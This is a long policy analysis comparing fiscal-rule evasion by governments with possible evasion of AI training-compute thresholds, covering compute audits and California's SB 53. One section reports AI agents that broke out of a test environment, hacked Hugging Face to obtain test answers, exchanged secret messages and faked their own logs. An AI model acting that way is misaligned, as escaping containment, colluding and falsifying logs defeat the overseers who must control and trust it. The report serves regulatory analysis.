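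The errors came to light in 2004, after Eurostat asked for more information and a new government ordered an audit. Greece revised its reported 2003 deficit from 1.7% to 4.6% of GDP and its debt from 102.6% to 109.9%. Unrecorded military spending alone had hidden 1.9 points of the 2000 deficit. According to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), Eurostat found misreporting on eleven issues.

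The Commission then asked for something close to audit powers, with in-depth visits to every country and a general right to information. EU governments granted less, allowing Eurostat to make these visits only where it saw substantial risks and requiring it to stay within the "purely statistical domain".

Eurostat used these powers on Greece far more than on any other country. By January 2010 it had made ten visits and issued five reservations, which are published warnings that it doubts a country's figures. The pressure had some effect. After the 2008 visits, for example, Greece raised its reported deficit for 2007 from 2.8% to 3.5%.

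### From 3.7% to 15.4%

The estimate of the 2009 deficit rose in several steps. The January 2010 figure below comes from a Council decision on EUR-Lex, the April 2010 figure from ForexLive (2010), and the last from the bank research note *Fiscal data revisions* (2010).

| Date | 2009 deficit, % of GDP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 3.7 | Greek forecast |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | New forecast, after a change of government |
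| January 2010 | 12.75 | Estimate after the year's end |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First reported outcome, with a reservation from Eurostat |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Outcome that Eurostat accepted |

Three-quarters of the increase from 3.7% to 15.4% came in the first step, when one forecast replaced another. Eurostat doesn't check forecasts, and the Commission attributed that revision to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. The full increase therefore overstates how much Greece had misreported.

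The 2008 deficit is better evidence, because that year was already over. Greece reported 5.0% of GDP in April 2009, and Eurostat accepted it. Greece raised the figure to 5.6% on 2 October and to 7.7% on 21 October. Unpaid hospital bills accounted for 1.1 points of the total 2.6-point increase. Corrections to the state budget, taxes, and the balances of social security and local government added about 0.3 points each.

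The Commission found that the statistics office had altered the figures for EU grants and lowered the hospital debt figures from its own survey. The accounting office, part of the finance ministry, had supplied wrong data on interest and on accounts outside the budget. The Commission called this deliberate misreporting.

It also doubted some of the corrections. The new finance ministry had told the statistics office to record €2.5 billion of hospital debts in 2008, without evidence that they belonged to that year. A new government has an interest in recording debts under its predecessor. The head of the statistics office complained to Eurostat of political interference, and Eurostat did not validate the October figures either.

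Even close scrutiny did not produce a reliable number quickly. In April 2010 Eurostat warned that it might revise the 2009 deficit by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and in November it revised the figure by 1.8 points.

### The currency swaps

Many accounts of the Greek case focus on currency swaps that the government arranged with Goldman Sachs. In a currency swap, a borrower exchanges its payments in one currency for payments in another. Suppose a government owes $1 billion when a dollar costs €1.10, so its debt is worth €1.1 billion. A bank agrees to swap the debt into euros at an outdated rate of €0.90. The recorded debt falls to €0.9 billion, and the government makes up the €200 million difference through higher payments later. The bank has in effect lent the government €200 million that does not appear in the debt figures.

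Goldman Sachs says its swaps of December 2000 and June 2001 cut Greece's debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3% to 103.7% of GDP. The bank and the Greek government say the swaps complied with Eurostat's rules at the time. The trade magazine *Risk* reported in *Eurostat rules described 'Greek-type' swap* that the deal resembled a blueprint in Eurostat's 2002 accounting guide. If the swaps did comply, they were creative accounting rather than false reporting.

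The swaps also played almost no part in the rise of the deficit. When the 2009 figure had already reached 13.6%, an EU official told reporters that they were "not in the numbers yet". In the 2008 revision, a correction for cancelled swaps accounted for less than 0.1 percentage points.

*Risk* reported on Greece's swap deal with Goldman in 2003, but Eurostat says it learned of the swaps only in early 2010. Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps* reports that a Goldman official testified otherwise. According to IBTimes UK, Eurostat now asks every country to declare such swaps in each half-yearly report. This is an improvement, but it still depends on Eurostat knowing what to ask and on governments answering truthfully.

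### Why five reservations were not enough

A reservation marks a figure as doubtful, but it doesn't give access to the government's accounts. The EU's rules relied on national officials to cooperate in good faith, and the Commission acknowledged that the rules had no provisions for deliberate misreporting or fraud.

Eurostat asked about Greece's hospital debts in April 2009, and the health ministry sent official documents certifying the amounts. Eurostat had no power to check the records behind those documents, so it published the deficit figure without a reservation.

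Eurostat had also been correcting Greece's methods, although part of the problem was false numbers. It settled each disputed method and closed the matter, but problems with EU grants, social security and hospitals recurred in 2009. The Commission concluded that Greece could have carried out the whole agreed action plan and still misreported its 2009 figures.

### Audit powers and fines

EU governments strengthened Eurostat's powers in July 2010. The European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011) explains that Eurostat could now examine the sources behind a country's statistics, how officials compiled them, and whether they covered every institution they should. Eurostat visited Greece several times in 2010 and lifted its reservation about the country's data in November. By then Greece had an independent statistical authority, as the euro countries'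 finance ministers noted in a statement (Eurogroup, 2010).

A 2011 regulation added fines. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Council of EU governments may fine a euro country up to 0.2% of its GDP if it misstates its deficit or debt intentionally or through serious negligence.

The earliest fine concerned the Spanish region of Valencia. The Council of the EU's *Deficit data in Valencia* (2015) records a fine of €18.93 million on Spain in July 2015. Spain had ignored years of reports from national auditors questioning Valencia's figures. Courthouse News put the fine at nearly $21 million and the maximum at nearly $3 billion, so Spain paid less than 1% of the maximum. The Council had reduced the fine because Spain cooperated and corrected the figures at once.

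In May 2018 the Council fined Austria €26.82 million over the state of Salzburg, according to Agence Europe (2018). European Commission investigators found that Salzburg had concealed bank accounts, assets and the borrowing that paid for them. Austria had to add €1.192 billion to its recorded debt for 2012, so the fine was about 2% of the hidden amount.

Both fines fell on national governments for figures that a region had got wrong. A similar rule for AI would make a parent company answer for the compute records of its affiliates.

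The earlier estimate of what AI developers risk assumed the maximum fine, €30 million for a firm with a turnover of €1 billion. If the Commission were as lenient as the Council was with Spain, the firm would pay about €0.2 million. The comparison is rough, because taxpayers bear a fine on a government, and regulators may be less reluctant to punish a company.

### Someone else's records

Outsiders could find these errors because others had recorded much of the same money. A government's bonds appear as assets in their holders' accounts, and its loans appear in its banks' books. Statisticians can therefore measure the debt without relying on the finance ministry and compare its growth with the deficit. Alves and colleagues describe this comparison as a routine quality check at Eurostat.

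Several of the alarms came from such comparisons. When Eurostat expressed a reservation in April 2008, it cited, among other problems, an unexplained discrepancy of 0.6% of GDP in the Greek accounts. In October 2009 Eurostat noticed that the new Greek figures did not match the government's quarterly financial accounts. The European Commission reported that Austria's statistics office and central bank both knew of sizeable inconsistencies in Salzburg's data.

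However, comparing the deficit with the change in debt doesn't detect omitted unpaid bills, the largest Greek item. EU debt figures include bonds, loans and deposits but leave out unpaid invoices. Suppose a hospital receives €1 billion of medicine and doesn't pay. Correct accounts add €1 billion to the deficit and nothing to the debt, which leaves a gap for statisticians to explain. If the ministry omits the bill, neither figure changes, so the false accounts show no such gap. The omission would show up only in the suppliers' books.

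A second record is also useless if nobody acts on it. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)93* (2017), Austria's statistics office knew by 6 December 2012 that Salzburg's accounts might be false but did not tell Eurostat until ten months later.

### Is there a second record for compute?

A training run has no lender whose records could be checked against the developer's figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. The American rule in the review was the 2023 executive order, which has been revoked, but the later state laws also rely on the developer's own count.

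Public documents are not enough to check developers' figures. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers had published about their models and judged only 21% directly verifiable. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies already know how much compute each model took and could publish the figures immediately. That would make gross errors easier to spot, but the figures would still come from the developers themselves.

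Other records exist that an auditor could compare with the developer's count. The table draws on Ansari's assessment for every row except the last.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing data | Chip-hours that each customer used | Omits chips the developer owns, and covers one provider at a time |
| Electricity use | Roughly how much computing took place | Cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing |
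| Counters built into chips | Operations performed | Existing counters are for debugging and are not tamper-resistant |
| Financial accounts | Money spent on compute | Prices per chip-hour are often secret |

Billing data and electricity meters are available now. Tamper-resistant counters would take chip companies an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

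Financial accounts have become more useful since Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, less than a third of it to serve customers. But Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the filing does not show how much Anthropic pays each cloud company. Spending is therefore only a rough guide to computation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $8.9 billion would buy about 4.5 billion chip-hours, but at $3 it would buy about 3 billion.

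None of these records could settle a close case, such as the earlier example in which one point of utilisation decided whether a model crossed the American threshold. But an electricity bill might well reveal that a developer had run its chips for twice as long as it reported.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

The compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose would allow a more systematic check. They are one version of verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that outside auditors would have to establish that the computing they can see matches the company's description, and that the company has no computing they cannot see.

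This amounts to a control total, although the proposal is meant for agreements to slow AI development rather than for today's thresholds. The auditor starts with the number of chips the company controls and calculates how many hours they could have run. The company must account for every one of those hours in its records, including hours when a chip was idle.

Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips. Over two weeks, or 336 hours, they provide 33.6 million chip-hours. The company's log looks like this:

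| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 15.0 |
| Training and other capabilities research | 11.0 |
| Safety research and monitoring | 3.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 2.0 |
| **Total logged** | **31.0** |
| **Control total** | **33.6** |
| **Unexplained** | **2.6** |

The log is internally consistent, so an auditor who saw only the log would find nothing missing. The control total shows that 2.6 million chip-hours are missing, or 7.7% of the company's capacity. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the gap persisted for 90 days, it would reach 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU threshold.

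The explanation might be innocent, such as new chips that no one had switched on or a fault in the logging software. The company could also make the gap disappear by adding 2.6 million chip-hours to the "idle" row. Electricity records would help check that entry, since the missing hours equal about 7,700 chips running continuously, and busy chips draw much more power than idle ones.

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that includes the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The sample is meant to help with disputes over what counts as capabilities work, which a control total can't resolve. They also want companies to publish through a channel with real liability, such as financial filings, so that executives have a strong reason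 to check the figures themselves. The Commission similarly recommended that each agency in Greece, where officials had exchanged some figures by telephone, certify and sign the numbers it supplied.

Judging by its proposed contents, the same log could also let an auditor check a model's reported training compute by adding up every job that contributed to that model. But at a company with 100,000 chips, a 6% error equals 6,000 chips, which could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At a company with a million chips, the same error would allow about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the American threshold. An audit accurate enough to check broad shares of compute could therefore still miss an entire covered model at a very large company.

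### Cloud providers and split workloads

Developers that rent chips leave a record with a third party, as borrowers do with a bank. Cloud companies already collect data on chip-hours, network traffic and electricity use for billing and maintenance. A developer could still divide a training job among several accounts or providers so that no single record shows its full size. Banks face the same problem when customers split cash deposits to avoid reporting rules.

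Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that combined cloud records would probably reveal such splitting. Their case depends on four assumptions: fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, those providers verify their customers' identities, they share reports with each other or a regulator, and the developer wants its model within about 18 months. Sharing between providers is only partly in place, and the conclusion rests on analysis of scenarios rather than a trial with real customers trying to avoid detection.

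Ansari reports a similar gap in research on software that recognises AI training from cloud data. The software was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model in cooperative conditions, but no one has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

### Costs and weak points

A full compute log would contain trade secrets, such as which projects a company was backing and how much compute each new method took. Auditors could keep the details confidential and publish only totals, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditors. Some customers' contracts also forbid the AI company to keep their conversations. Dean and Larsen's log would not include those transcripts, so an auditor would have less evidence of what those customers used the compute for.

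The auditor also has to be independent and willing to report bad news. Greece's statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry whose numbers it handled. Valencia's auditors did warn of problems, but Spain ignored them. An AI auditor should therefore be required to report unresolved discrepancies directly to the regulator, especially if the company being audited pays the auditor's fees.

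The most serious weakness is an incomplete control total. If the company in the example had another 10,000 chips at a site the auditor did not know about, the log could match the total while a tenth more computing went unrecorded. The auditor therefore needs outside evidence of the number of chips, such as chipmakers' sales records and cloud contracts. Very large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, but rented chips, an affiliate's chips and smaller sites are easier to leave out.

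Even a complete total may not be enough for agreements between rival countries. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that aggregate figures provide little evidence of whether a country is secretly developing AI, so inspectors would need evidence about individual computing jobs.

Under today's thresholds, a developer that falsely reports a total below 10^26 FLOP also escapes any audit, as in Illinois. A regulator could prevent this by requiring an audited log from every company that controls more than a certain number of chips, because the regulator could check the number of chips before anyone had counted a model's compute.

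## How AI and chip developers have behaved so far, and where the comparison fails

The clearest case of a company designing a product to fit under a compute limit is how Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, responded to US export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips that met the first threshold but not the second.

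### Chips built to an export limit

The performance score multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia's substitute, the A800, was the same chip with slower links. In 2023 Nvidia made the H800 from its next model, the H100, in the same way.

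| Chip | Performance score | Link speed, GB per second | Limit in force | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 4,800 and 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 4,800 and 600 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 and 600 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 4,800 and 600 | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2,400 for a chip of its density | No |

This was substitution rather than creative accounting, because the new chips really did exchange data more slowly. Nvidia also said openly in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test.

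The slower links lengthen training only a little. Suppose a training step on the original chips spends 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% on moving data between chips. The A800's transfers take 1.5 times as long, so the step takes 5% longer. The H800's take 2.25 times as long, so the step takes 12.5% longer. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by writing software that moves less data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and designed the training partly around their slow links.

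The Bureau closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test. Chips that scored 4,800 or more now required a licence regardless of link speed, and so did lower-scoring chips with enough performance per square millimetre. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. The change immediately restricted the A800 and H800.

Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score is 1.3% below the new limit for a chip of its density. It has the full link speed of the H100, which the rules no longer counted. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies against redesigning a chip around a particular cut-off, saying "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, this time on the basis of its memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion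 on unsold stock and orders it could not cancel. In July the government told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

Nvidia had much stronger reasons to design products to fall just under a limit than an AI developer has today. The export rule came close to a ban on sales, and the restricted markets had supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Its response was also easy to see, because chip specifications are public and anyone can compare a chip's performance figure of 2,368 with the limit of 2,400.

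### Whether public data could show bunching

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has deliberately kept a model below a legal compute threshold. This is only weak evidence that none has, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and developers seldom publish how much compute they use.

Researchers could look for bunching instead, but the data are poor. According to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimates in April 2025 put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. With so few models above 10^26, researchers cannot tell whether a gap there means developers are avoiding the threshold or have not yet reached that range. Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so the small number of cases should eventually stop being the main obstacle.

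A test for bunching would still face two other obstacles. It has to compare the actual totals with what they would have been without the threshold, but Kumar and Manning could not identify a standard statistical distribution that fitted past training compute well. Their data also under-represent models well below the frontier, because they come from the research organisation Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes models for reasons such as high cost, wide use or record performance.

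The other obstacle is error in the estimates. Suppose ten developers stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the estimates for these models could fall anywhere between about 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cluster would disappear.

The European Commission has better data than any researcher. Developers must notify it of models starting at 10^25, so its files should cover both sides of the American threshold of 10^26. The files cannot show bunching under the EU's own threshold, because developers don't have to report models below it. Bunching under the American threshold would also be harder to detect because the Commission accepts a 30% error, so a model that really took 1.1 × 10^26 could appear in the files as 8.5 × 10^25.

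### Anthropic's disclosure

The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises a post on X from 4 December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. He also wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes post-training.

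The word "most" allows for larger models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of AI models, replied to that post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He thought the models below that threshold probably included several versions of Opus, the next size down.

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. If they were under 10^26, his estimate was at least three times the true figure and on the wrong side of the legal threshold. He now suspects that he misjudged the number format, how busy the chips were, and how much text Anthropic used for a model of that size, all of which an outsider has to guess.

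The disclosure fits a company that was simply saving on compute, though it could look like the fiscal pattern, with a company's models clustering on the lenient side of a line. A developer aiming for the line would stop just short of it, because cutting compute further would weaken the model for no legal benefit. McCandlish said that in many cases the models used considerably less than 10^26.

Anthropic would also have gained little by keeping a model under the threshold. If any of its models exceeds 10^26, the company is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. Keeping another model under the threshold would spare it only the duties attached to that model, such as the transparency report on release, and Anthropic already publishes long reports on its models.

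### How efficiency moves models under a fixed line

Developers would have drifted below 10^26 even if no law mentioned it. Research cited earlier found that better methods were worth a doubling of the training budget about every nine months. If that rate had held since the first compute threshold appeared in October 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability would have fallen like this:

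| Date | Compute for the same ability, FLOP | Above the American threshold? | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | At the line | Yes |
| July 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| April 2025 | 2.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| January 2026 | 1.25 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| October 2026 | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

The table assumes a steady rate, but real progress comes in jumps. Nesov thinks the methods that became available in 2026 were together equivalent to about three times as much compute. If Anthropic needed 3 × 10^26 operations to train Fable 5.0, it could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26. The compute needed would fall from well above the American threshold to the edge of it, even if nobody had considered the law.

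McCandlish similarly said that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms and that training compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expected. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

### Does avoiding the threshold cost capability?

The main argument that compute thresholds resist gaming comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They reason that a developer who cuts training compute to escape a threshold will generally end up with a less capable model, which also poses less risk, so the evasion itself would achieve much of what the regulator wants. They acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but describe this as gradual technical progress rather than active circumvention.

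The argument holds only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and under that condition it remains valid after the events of 2026. Anthropic's most efficient methods would presumably have produced an even better model with 3 × 10^26 than with 10^26, so a company that limited its compute to avoid the law would have ended up with a less capable model.

The condition fails when regulators compare models over time. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 is more capable than one trained with 2 × 10^26 a year earlier, the totals are a poor guide to which is riskier. Heim and Koessler foresaw this too, and gave rising efficiency as a reason to consider lowering thresholds. They also listed reasons to raise them, such as evidence that models at the current threshold are low-risk. But they expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually,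 and McCandlish's figures suggest that it weakened a great deal within a year.

Heim and Koessler's advice on what to count has held up less well. They recommended that thresholds cover only pre-training compute. They reasoned that research linking compute to performance dealt with pre-training, that fine-tuning used little compute (usually about 1% of the pre-training total and at most about 14%), and that developers repeat fine-tuning too often to keep measuring it. Yet they also reported that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

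Together, those figures would mean that developers could stay below a threshold without giving up capability. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and spends another 14% on post-training. If the post-training were worth a fivefold increase in compute, the model would perform like one pre-trained with 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, yet a count of pre-training alone would leave it below the American threshold. The method California adopted also counts post-training, which brings the total to about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold.

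Post-training has also grown since 2024. DeepSeek's 20% for R1 exceeded the largest share that Heim and Koessler reported for language models. Their argument that avoiding the threshold reduces capability is therefore stronger under the laws as written than under the version they recommended, though the model in the example exceeds the threshold by only 3% under the current count.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

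In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

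OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He did not say which of two possible thresholds he meant.

One is the definition of an incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
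2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The statute sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

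Nobody reported a death or injury at Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third kinds, and the damage was far less than the second requires. The fourth is arguable. The agents faked their logs, and their developer had designed the evaluation to test hacking skills rather than provoke deception, so a regulator that wanted the report could have argued that the exception for evaluations did not apply. But it would also have had to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

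The other possible explanation is the compute threshold. All four definitions concern frontier models, so the law does not cover an incident with a model that took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, however serious the incident is. McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Outsiders cannot check this explanation without knowing how much compute the models involved took to train.

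The rest of the public evidence points mainly to the definition. The emergency office later told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That statement concerns which kinds of incident must be reported. The statute's findings, in AGORA's copy, describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, and these agents were still in testing.

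OpenAI's proposed remedy fits the same explanation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. It also proposed a new kind of reportable incident, in which a model could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Both changes apply only to frontier models, so they would not cover a repeat of the attack if the models involved were below the compute threshold.

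One remark at the hearing could support either explanation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Pho takes her to mean the threat levels that require a report, but she could also have meant the compute threshold.

Both gaps may have applied. On the state's reading, the definition alone excluded the break-in, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have made it reportable. Legislators had narrowed the law themselves, and none of this was evasion by OpenAI. A bill analysis by the California Assembly records amendments that excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Whistleblower protections still covered smaller models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told a committee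 in 2025 that the 10^26 threshold matched the one in his earlier bill, SB 1047, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

### What the companies and their critics want

Anthropic supported SB 53 and, according to McCandlish, regarded the 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. That recommendation may have concerned regulation generally rather than SB 53, since Constantin described OpenAI in August as the first major AI company to ask for changes to that law. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating AI research, as well as the size of a single training run.

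A regulated company does not often ask for a stricter limit on itself. McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and more of its models would be covered. But Anthropic also has a reason to favor the lower threshold. It already employs people to write safety reports, so each additional model adds little expense, while a newcomer would have to build a compliance team from nothing.

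OpenAI's public request was about which stage of development and which incidents the law covers. None of the changes Constantin lists involves the compute threshold. Pho notes that OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, opposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he spoke on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOPs, roughly 100 times the threshold, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would reach smaller firms. This would give an advantage to larger companies, which could absorb the cost more easily.

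Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. At the €3.5 million a year assumed earlier, compliance would take 7% of the revenue of a company earning €50 million, and about 0.02% at one earning €20 billion. But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers, so a revenue test like California's could exempt small ones. McCandlish's post, four days later, also weakened the comparison with 10^27. If several frontier models took less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the compute of a 10^25 threshold.

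In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked together to defeat security protocols, and the state's review followed on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's press release, lists the review's recommendations. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors.

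Standards that applied to every company would make the compute threshold matter less. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the department must consider in its yearly review of the law's definitions. The department should favour definitions that are simple and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. Compute meets both criteria better than capability tests do.

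### How companies differ from governments

Finance ministries and AI companies face different pressures, so evidence about the ministries can lead to wrong predictions about the companies. Some of these differences should make AI developers less likely than ministries to evade rules, and others should make them more likely.

**Sovereignty.** The EU could audit Greek statistics only after governments agreed to let it, and it has fined governments lightly. Authorities don't need a company's consent to investigate it. California's Attorney General could announce an investigation into OpenAI without its permission, and a court can order a company to hand over its logs. This makes evasion less likely. Unlike a government, however, a company can leave. Kumar and Manning note that rules could discourage companies from releasing covered models in a market at all, though that would be open avoidance.

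An AI developer above the threshold takes on extra duties but can still sell its model, whereas Nvidia could not sell the A100 in China without a licence. This milder consequence makes developers less likely to evade today's thresholds. California's proposals would make evasion more likely, because a company that might face a shutdown order or a cap has far more reason to stay outside the law than one that has to write a report. The cost-of-evasion model predicts the same shift.

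AI developers can lose customers to a slightly better model within weeks, whereas governments do not lose their citizens to a neighbour that runs a larger deficit. On balance, this competition makes substitution through real cuts in training compute less likely, except where the saving is worth making anyway. Developers that want to escape a duty are more likely to use creative accounting, counting their compute more favourably.

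A parliament has to debate and pass a budget, whereas AI companies normally treat training compute as a trade secret. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's figures would hurt the company competitively.

The Hugging Face inquiry shows how far a company can control what outsiders see. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, looked at 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Secrecy is probably the most important difference from fiscal rules that makes evasion more likely.

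**Few actors.** Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. That is too few for the statistical methods economists used on deficits, but few enough for a small team of inspectors to examine each one. Such small numbers should make evasion less likely if the regulator has a right to see the logs. Without that right, they make evasion harder to detect, because there are too few ordinary cases to make an unusual one stand out.

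A deficit limit of 3% of GDP means roughly the same thing from one year to the next because it grows with the economy. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP stays fixed while training methods improve, so models trained with less compute than that become more capable each year. Developers therefore have less need to evade the threshold, since they can wait for better methods. Deliberate evasion should become rarer while the number of powerful models outside the law grows.

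A developer that miscounted its compute to stay under the threshold could also attribute its low total to a more efficient training method, much as a finance minister can blame a missed forecast on a weak economy. Such claims would often be true, and the evidence would be in code that the company keeps secret.

A threshold defined relative to the largest run so far would behave more like a share of GDP. Kumar and Manning find that the number of models it covers would stay fairly stable, while the number above a fixed threshold would grow faster each year. California cannot adopt such a definition quickly because it would need a new statute. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but the legislature replaced that power with a yearly report to itself.

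## Which rule designs resisted evasion, and why

Some fiscal rules have restrained governments with little visible evasion. American states are useful to compare because nearly all have a balanced-budget rule, but the rules differ in when they apply and who enforces them.

### Year-end limits and elected courts

Some states require a balanced budget only at the start of the year. Suppose a state plans to spend $10 billion and forecasts $10 billion of revenue, but collects only $9.7 billion. It has still obeyed a start-of-year rule. Under a year-end rule that forbids carrying the deficit over, it must close the $300 million gap before the year ends.

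*Balanced Budget Rules and Public Deficits* (Bohn and Inman, 1996) compared the budgets of 47 states from 1970 to 1991. Limits significantly raised surpluses only when they applied at year-end, were written into the state constitution, and were enforced by a supreme court elected by voters. Start-of-year limits, limits in ordinary statutes, and constitutional limits under politically appointed courts made no significant difference.

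Inman estimated the size of these effects in a companion paper, which NBER's *Balanced Budget Rules Work Only if Strictly Interpreted and Enforced* summarises. A year-end limit improved a state's balance by an average of $100 per resident, about 6% of the average budget, and cut the chance of a year-end deficit from one in four to one in ten. States put about $80 of the $100 into reserves for bad years. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower spending.

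Of the 36 states with year-end limits, 21 elected their supreme court judges, and their balances were $96 per resident better than those of the 15 that appointed them. If the limits' $100 effect is an average over all 36 states, they improved balances by roughly $140 per resident under elected courts and $44 under appointed ones. Inman attributes the difference to elected judges' greater independence from the politicians who write the budget. Germany's 2023 ruling against the €60 billion transfer also came from a court outside the budget process.

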